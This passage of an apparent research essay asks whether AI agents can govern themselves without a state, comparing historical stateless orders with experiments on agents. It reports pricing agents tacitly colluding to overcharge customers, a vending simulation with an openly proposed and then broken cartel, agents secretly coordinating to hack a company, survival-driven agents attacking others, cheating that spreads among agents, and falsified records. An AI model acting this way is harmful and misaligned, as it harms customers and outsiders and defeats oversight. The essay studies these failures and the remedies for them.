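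These accounts are compatible, because a guild could buy a monopoly from its own ruler and use the threat of losing it to hold members together against a foreign ruler. Customers at home would then have paid for the merchants' safety abroad. They might still have gained if the goods would not have arrived otherwise, but it isn't clear how often this happened. The public courts at Champagne show that merchants did not always need a guild to trade safely.

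Dessi and Ogilvie also conclude, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, that merchant guilds used their internal trust for both beneficial and harmful ends. Ogilvie argues more broadly that institutions can survive for centuries because they serve powerful groups, even if they are inefficient. This weakens any argument that treats the long life of a stateless order as evidence that it was good for the people who lived under it.

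A marketplace for AI agents could be in the ruler's position. If it charged 5 per cent of sales, it would earn $7 a day from the water cartel and $6 from competing sellers. It would therefore have a small incentive to keep cheaper sellers out, unless customers could easily buy elsewhere.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Research on AI cartels usually starts from an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in each of 300 periods. They were told to maximise long-run profit. They saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and did not know that the competitor was a machine. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

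The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it produced an average price of 1.69. The other repeated the importance of profit and led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

Fear of retaliation was part of the reason the agents kept prices high. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set higher prices. The agents also tended to cut their prices after the other agent did, but this is weaker evidence of a cartel because ordinary competitors do the same.

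Fish and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the GPT-4 test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. With the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1. Its prices were usually above the competitive level with the profit-focused instructions, but averaged slightly below it with the other instructions.

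### When the high prices broke down

If these agents behave like a cartel, prices should fall when a cartel becomes harder to sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They varied how far ahead the agents were instructed to look, what data the agents had and the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
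|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. In the water example, five sellers would each earn only $8 a day from the cartel, while one who undercut the rest would still earn $30. If competition then pushed the price down to $1.10, δ would have to be at least 0.79 for the cartel to hold. The result for three sellers does not fit, although three sellers did take longer than two to settle on a price.

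Patience may matter less than the table suggests. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones, and this hardly changed the prices those agents set. The two studies may disagree because Keppo and colleagues gave agents different time horizons, while Fish and colleagues' instruction did not say how much to discount the future.

The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest takes every customer. Agents that chose a new price each period after reading the full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and drew prices from a range they updated only periodically, moved towards competitive prices. These set-ups differ in several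 ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices. But together with the result for unequal data in the table, it suggests that the shared records honest traders need can also keep prices high.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. But an agent that prices competitively in the test might not do so once a firm gives it different data or it faces a different rival.

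Garra compared three remedies, with seven runs of each. Under the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.73 with no remedy. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 1.58. Deducting expected damages from the profits of agents that overcharged reduced it to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47, even though nobody told the agents about the deductions. Adding a third seller that picked prices at random reduced it to 1.33, below the competitive level of 1.38 for three sellers. Part of that fall comes from the added competition, but the other sellers also cannot threaten one that ignores their prices.

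A larger experiment supports the finding that penalties work better than warnings. In 2024, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* showed that agents selling several products divided the markets between them without being told to. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran a similar market 90 times under each of three regimes. With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions produced no reliable improvement. Under the third regime, a program checked the market's public results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list, and severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

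The sellers would have had no reason to adopt these penalties. The researchers imposed them, as a competition authority would, on behalf of customers who were not players in the game. An order in which only the sellers make and enforce the rules has nobody to act for the customers.

### A cartel with no one to enforce it

Agents that can send messages sometimes propose cartels openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs simulations in which models manage competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a mid-2026 run in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another.

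Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded a fine or disqualification, but management never intervened.

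This betrayal saved customers only a cent a bottle, but it shows that agents willing to form a cartel may not be able to sustain it. According to *Collusion Course* (Blumberg, 2022), some human cartels last for decades and others collapse within a few years. An enforcer that punished every broken promise would have made Sol's cartel more stable.

Models also differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Mixing models may not prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 paper on sellers who could message one another, found that groups using several models did not always collude less than groups using one.

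### Who the outsiders would be

Customers are the most obvious outsiders, but an order among agents could also harm people who don't use agents. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between items, such as products, described by people and by other language models. The models favoured machine-written descriptions more strongly than human judges did. If shopping agents have this bias, a person who writes their own advertisement may lose sales to someone whose agent wrote one, even if their products are equally good.

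Some people may have no choice about dealing with agents. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical welfare system in which norms that emerge among AI agents end up determining how claimants are scored. Those claimants would be in a much weaker position than shoppers, who can at least try another seller.

An agent's own principal can be an outsider if the agents' norms serve the agents or other principals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, so shoppers pay more even though the platforms and sellers never agreed to anything. A selling agent's principal may profit from a cartel but be liable for it. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official's warning to companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also show that asking GPT-4 whether it would help a merchant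 collude produced the answer no, so a merchant could ask in good faith and still end up in a cartel.

There is little evidence that agents side with other agents because they are agents. The bias that Laurito and colleagues found is a preference for a kind of text, and it need not involve loyalty to the writer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Those agents cooperated against what people wanted, but they may have been pursuing a shared task. In the vending simulation, Opus told Sol that it would not report the broken deal to management, because it considered the move competitive and not fraudulent. Sol did report Opus, however, so loyalty among agents does not explain both decisions.

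### Why people might still want agents to keep rules

Enforceable norms among agents would also protect people, because an agent's losses normally fall on its principal. In April 2026 Anthropic published Project Deal, in which 69 employees each had a Claude agent that bought and sold real goods for them. According to the blogger dgallitelli, the agents negotiated only with one another, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. If one agent had cheated another, a person would have been left with the bad purchase.

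Customers could even be better off with a cartel that prevents fraud than with no enforcement. Suppose that without enforcement water costs $1.20 a bottle, but one bottle in five never arrives. Customers then pay an average of $1.50 for each bottle they receive. If enforcement ended the fraud but let the sellers fix the price at $1.40, customers would still save 10 cents a bottle. They would save another 20 cents if the rules stopped fraud and competition kept the price at $1.20.

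Buyers' agents could help bring that about. They can compare every seller's price with almost no effort, so a seller who undercuts a cartel would quickly win customers. But the other sellers would notice the cut just as quickly and could retaliate. Buyers also have an interest in rules against price-fixing, so an order in which their agents help make the rules is less likely to protect a cartel than one run by sellers. People without agents would still depend on someone else to protect their interests.

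## Whether the inference from human societies to AI agents holds

The argument for self-governing agents has three premises: some human populations kept order without a state, identifiable mechanisms made this possible, and AI agents can meet the conditions those mechanisms require. The first premise is historical, and people have doubted it because few stateless orders seem to have lasted and many of those that did had a state nearby.

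### Whether stateless orders could last

In a debate among four economists, Leeson argued in *Anarchy Unbound* that people without a state usually find a way to cooperate when they have enough to gain. He uses one of his cases to answer an old objection to boycotts, that they are useless against someone strong enough to take what he wants.

In late nineteenth-century Angola, middlemen travelled inland to collect goods for export and were strong enough to rob the villages that produced them. So the villagers produced nothing in advance. A middleman who found nothing to steal could go home empty-handed or pay for goods to collect later. When he returned, only the goods he had paid for were there to take. He also needed the villagers who owed him goods to be alive and able to work, so he had a reason to protect them from other raiders.

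Randall Holcombe, who agreed with most of Leeson's essay, replied that in such cases both sides lose if the exchange doesn't happen, but strong men who settle as rulers can keep taking by force. He feared that firms selling protection would turn into mafias, and the mafias into governments.

We can't tell from the record how often this happened, because orders that fail early leave fewer traces. Suppose 100 communities try to live without a state and 90 fail within a generation. If half of the ten survivors leave records but only one in 30 of the failures does, historians will find five successes and three failures, and the success rate will appear to be just over 60% instead of 10%.

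The first premise still holds despite this objection, because it is only that some populations enforced norms without a state, and five successes are enough to support that. The bias matters more for the conclusion, because anyone deciding whether to let agents govern themselves needs to know how often such orders fail, which is hard to estimate from a collection of famous successes.

In a review of Leeson's later book, *Anarchy Unbound*, Skaperdas (2014) gives two reasons to expect self-governance to fail. First, self-governing groups tend to stay small, because too many members of a large group leave the work to others, and armed hierarchies then subdue the small groups. Second, outsiders won't leave a stateless area alone if its troubles reach them, and other governments want a single body they can hold to account. Almost 2.5 million of about 10 million Somalis had fled abroad or within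 the country, and Somali pirates disrupted shipping through the Red Sea. Skaperdas concludes that self-governance could be better for most people and still not be viable.

Bruce Benson, a defender of stateless orders, partly agrees. He argued in the same debate that such orders are stable internally but vulnerable to outsiders who have less to lose by fighting, especially when wealth is in land, which its owners can't move. He also conceded that markets "have failed to prevent the concentration of coercive power". Leeson answered that small governments don't stay small either. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a minimal state, but it gives no reason to think a stateless order would last.

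Both of Skaperdas's reasons apply to AI agents in some form. An agent can move between computers in minutes, but it always needs chips and electricity, which are about as hard to move as farmland. Whoever controls the data centres could therefore demand a share of what agents earn. And if agents harm people, governments will have the same reason to step in that they had with the pirates.

### Whether states were in the background

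Most of the well-documented cases had a public authority nearby, partly because courts and notaries keep records. Leeson's best counterexample is international trade, which by his figures was approaching a quarter of world output even though no world government enforces contracts. Dani Rodrik objected that traders rely on private arbitrators whose decisions national courts will enforce.

Leeson replied that the treaty behind this enforcement, the New York Convention, dates only from 1958. World exports of goods had already passed $300 billion (in 1990 dollars) by 1948, and the United States and Britain didn't join the convention until the 1970s. He also cited an International Chamber of Commerce estimate that losing parties comply voluntarily with 90 per cent of its arbitrators' decisions.

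This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a trader who pays to keep a court from seizing his goods still counts as complying voluntarily. Even before 1958, traders could sue in national courts, and a 1927 Geneva convention committed a smaller group of countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Leeson's second reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that nobody stands above countries to enforce their treaties, so even if treaties support trade, the treaties themselves must be self-enforcing. But there are only about 200 countries, none can be copied or quietly renamed, and each has courts inside its own borders. They show that a few permanent organisations can keep agreements without a higher authority. This is encouraging for agreements among AI companies or marketplaces, but it is much weaker evidence about millions of short-lived agents.

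Rodrik claimed more broadly that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up". He quoted Avinash Dixit's explanation that personal networks cost little to start, but each new partner is less familiar and so more expensive to deal with. Courts are expensive to set up but cheap to use afterwards. Suppose the first partner costs $1 to check, the second $2 and so on, while courts cost $5,000 to set up and $1 per partner. The network is cheaper with 50 partners, at $1,275 against $5,050 for the courts, but with 200 partners it costs $20,100 against $5,200.

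Software could keep checks on traders from getting harder as their number grows, because looking up the millionth trader in a shared record takes no more work than looking up the first. Scale may therefore be less of a problem for agents than it was for people. But somebody has to build the record and keep it accurate, so the agents would have something closer to Dixit's formal institution than to a personal network.

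Leeson also argued that traders can screen out cheats in advance instead of punishing them later. Long-distance traders in precolonial Africa adopted the religious practices or customs of the strangers they wanted to trade with. Suppose adopting them costs a trader 3. An honest trader who earns 1 from each of five deals gains 2 overall, while a cheat who takes 2 and has to leave loses 1. An AI agent can imitate almost any custom without spending anything, so adopting customs would not screen out cheats. A deposit or a fee for a name could, but only if it is high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

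### Which device did the work

The second premise is that particular devices produced order, but most communities used several at once. The Maghribis had courts as well as reputation, and Somali elders arranged compensation under the threat of revenge. It is hard to say what would have happened without any one of them. Leeson himself says that there is no "blueprint" for statelessness, since each solution reflects its own time and place.

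Models and experiments can test the devices separately, and they show that each can deter cheating under stated conditions. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that each device is a possible means of keeping order, though history shows them working mainly in combination. Valencia's small fines worked alongside monitoring by neighbours, so a designer who copies only the fines leaves out part of what worked there.

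### What people had and agents lack

The third premise is weaker. Human orders could rely on kinship, shame, and the fact that people live only once and take years to raise. Because people typically discard an agent after one task, *Agent Contracts* (2026) replaces penalties with software that stops any agent that exceeds its budget. This works for whoever runs the software, but not for a stranger who makes a deal with the agent.

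It is less clear whether shame would work on AI agents. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that language models act as if some things mattered to them because they learned from text by people to whom those things did matter. They describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing others argue for the opposite choice. Five of six models gave way more often under social pressure, such as when the ballot carried their name or they would have to keep working with the others.

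So agents may respond to disapproval to some extent. But Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change, then do the same thing again. An experimenter testing whether a sanction works therefore has to check whether the agent's behaviour changes afterwards.

Some models also act as if they wanted to survive. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents learned that they would die if they ran out of energy. When a task required them to cross a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33 per cent in several models. A threat of deletion might therefore deter some agents, but it could also make them dangerous. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents at rates above 80 per cent.

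### What agents have and people lacked

Agents could also make commitments that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss games in which each player can read the other's source code. Suppose both players in the cheating game submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program cheats, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even if they will never meet again and nobody keeps a record. Moshe Tennenholtz published this result in 2004.

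Language-model agents would struggle to imitate this. Their instructions are often private, two honest agents may run different models, and nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its billions of parameters. Each agent would also need proof that the program it had inspected was the one running. A trusted third party could provide that proof, but the agents would then depend on that party.

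Exact records are another advantage, if nobody can tamper with them. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a 2025 model by Pei in which players can manipulate what others learn about their past. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they last a moderate time. So when records are unreliable, a longer future may not make honesty easier to sustain, as it always does in the simple cheating game.

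### A sample of one

Gurney and Morstatter raise a more general doubt about reasoning from people to agents. Historians have studied many institutions, but humans ran all of them. Every participant had private thoughts, learned skills slowly and remained one person. They argue that the human record is therefore a sample "of size one" in the capacities that matter for agents. Similarly, a drug trial on ten thousand adults is limited evidence of how the drug affects children.

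The objection weakens negative conclusions from human history as well as positive ones. Collective liability worked among Somali clans but might fail among agents, and private judges might work among agents even though they probably never ran the Champagne fairs. For the same reason, a list of human devices may leave out the best ones for agents. In one of Gurney and Morstatter's simulated markets, for example, an agent and its copy owed work jointly but kept separate accounts. In a limited search, Gurney and Morstatter found partial precedents for this arrangement in company law and elsewhere, but no complete human equivalent.

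Some of the earlier reasoning doesn't depend on that sample. The calculation that cheating pays when δ is below one half applies to any player that pursues its own payoffs, human or AI. Human societies also differed a great deal in size, how fast news travelled and how easily members could leave, so we can still learn about the effects of those conditions by comparing societies. But no human society has had members who could make a hundred copies of themselves, so we can't learn from these comparisons what happens when members can.

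Agents are also not completely separate from humans, since they learned from human writing. If Anagnou and Salge are right that models inherit some human responses to social pressure, human history may be a better guide to today's agents than to software trained in some other way. Agents still compete for computing power, time and reliable checks on one another's work. Gurney and Morstatter accept that a careful search for new institutions may keep leading back to familiar ones, which would suggest that human institutions solve problems any traders would have.

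### What the experiments supplied for free

Experiments on agents might settle the third premise if history can't, but nearly all of them gave the agents something that a population without a central authority would have to provide for itself.

| Experiment | Identity | Records | Who judged a breach | Who carried out the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues: reputation | Fixed | Accurate record of recent rounds | Players, from visible moves | Other players |
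| Tewolde and colleagues: contracts | Fixed | Software recorded every move | Software | Software |
| Fish and colleagues: pricing | Fixed | Both sellers' past prices | Sellers, from visible prices | The other seller, by cutting its price |
| Ye and Steinhardt: reports | Fixed | Platform kept them | A small language model | Platform |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues: groups | Fixed | No record of how centres treated others | Software | Software, which made exploited members leave |
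| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: market | Fixed | Public market results | A program | The same program |

None of these experiments let an agent change its name, forge a record or bribe a judge. Agents carried out the penalties themselves only in the pricing and reputation experiments. Two sellers who faced each other in every period kept to a tacit agreement to overcharge customers, while players who kept changing partners did badly. The best evidence that agents can enforce an agreement on their own therefore comes from fixed pairs.

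Real markets may supply the same things cheaply, as card networks already do for some purchases, but then the card network is the authority.

The experimenters also gave agents a reason to care about their scores. Anagnou and Salge point out that most such studies tell agents to maximise a score or explain how they will earn points. Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game with three models that are now old. Agents had to finish with as many units as possible, and only the better-scoring half of each generation survived. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. When agents could spend units to punish one another, Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

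Outside a laboratory, the payoffs may be much less clear. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent, because its training rewarded helpfulness. Nobody can predict from a table of payoffs which norms a thousand such agents would develop.

A group can also punish the people or agents who enforce a norm. Anagnou and Salge report that Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful in a game where they could punish cheats and those who let cheats off. In two of ten runs, almost everyone cheated and the agents punished anyone who objected. They seem to have regarded the punishers as the ones disrupting order.

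When agents write their own contracts, a further problem is how an outside enforcer could know what they agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) examines this problem and tests agreements ranging from formal terms to ordinary language. It found that agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

### What agents have done in less structured settings

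Moltbook is a social network where people's AI agents post and reply to one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents there responded to posts that urged others to do something. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they examined 39,026 posts, about 18 per cent of which contained such instructions. Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm, for example by warning against them.

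This is the closest thing so far to norm enforcement that arose without an experiment designed to produce it. But a critical reply has little effect on its target unless the target cares about it, and Manik and Wang had no records of what agents did afterwards. *Form Without Function* adds that Manik and Wang did not trace the behaviour to the instruction files that Moltbook gives to agents. If those files tell agents to discourage risky behaviour, the replies may show obedience to the platform more than a norm among its members.

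Anagnou and Salge suggest a test in which researchers replay logs from a real population, prevent the agents from rewarding or punishing one another, and see whether the behaviour continues. If it does, other agents' reactions were not maintaining it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar approach in simulated societies. It removes social learning in one test, and reputation and choice of partners in another, to see which of them the norms depend on.

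The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another case, from a Google DeepMind paper in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the practice suddenly spread. Other agents tried to counter the cheats but lacked the tools. Agents may therefore be willing to enforce a rule without being asked, but they also need the means to enforce it.

The AI Village gives models from several companies their own computers and a shared goal. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains that the agents can send emails, build websites and coordinate with one another. People could originally join the agents' chat, but AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that it is now for agents only. It gives the loss of human help as one reason why a 2026 charity fundraiser raised less than the previous year's, although the agents were more capable.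 People therefore contributed to the earlier successes. The organisers also choose the members and set the goals, so the Village provides little evidence about order among strangers.

Other populations are designed to last longer than a single task. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated society whose agents have limited resources and eventually disappear. Anything an agent learns is lost unless it tells other agents or leaves a record in the environment. A norm could outlast the agents who first followed it in the same way, but newcomers would have to enforce it as well as remember it.

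### Human law or private order

People who agree that agents need enforceable rules disagree about where those rules should come from. Hadfield and Koh argue that markets depend on legal identity, which agents lack. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments require agents to register and require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. A government could then shut a dangerous agent out of the market by revoking its registration, without finding the computer it runs on.

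Registration does not settle who pays for the harm an agent causes. The law could hold an agent's principal liable for everything it does, but Hadfield and Koh note that legal systems rarely hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Or a legal person, such as Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, could pay. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill of this kind and that Delaware has introduced a similar one.

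In a design from an August 2026 workshop, an agent's identifier works like a car's number plate. It doesn't reveal the agent's principal to everyone, but a registry can trace the identifier to the principal. The system would need to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Companies could adopt it without any new law.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that penalties after the fact will not be enough. They call an agent that obeys the law only when it suits its principal an "AI henchman". Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $1,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so a henchman would take the shortcut, while a law-following agent would refuse because it is illegal. The law would give law-following agents duties without necessarily giving them rights, and in high-stakes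 settings an operator might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

This approach relies on something like conscience to enforce norms, and adds an official inspection because outsiders can't see an agent's character. O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for requiring this of agents that exercise government power, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They are unsure when such a requirement would be justified elsewhere, so their argument doesn't settle how to govern shopping agents.

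In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) relies more on private incentives. In his scheme, basic registration gives an agent an identifier, and standard registration adds details such as its function and who deployed it. Full registration also requires a bond held by a smart contract and an agreed procedure for disputes. Insurers could use the records to price each agent's risk, and he expects the system to sustain itself without government mandates.

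Standard registration attracts operators by offering them legal protection, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists protection from liability among the ways the scheme takes legal effect. Protection from lawsuits is valuable only because courts would otherwise hear them, so even this proposal depends on the state. A stateless version would have to attract operators only with better terms from insurers and trading partners.

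Hadfield and the advocates of private ordering disagree about the third premise, specifically whether a private order can deal with people who never joined it. Hadfield argues that private regimes can manage relations only among their own members and the parties to a deal, so protecting anyone else requires public registration. Werbach's scheme depends on enough operators finding it worthwhile to join. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the authority of human law and are concerned with whether an agent will obey it when nobody is likely to catch the breach.

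Suppose Ann's agent floods Ben's website with requests while comparing prices, and the site goes down for a day. Ben has no contract with Ann and doesn't belong to a registry. Under Hadfield's proposal, he could find out who is responsible for the agent and sue. A law-following agent might have avoided the damage if it had recognised that the flood was unlawful. Under a purely private scheme, Ben could claim on the agent's bond only if the registry's rules let outsiders claim, and the members who pay for the bonds would have little reason to adopt such a rule.
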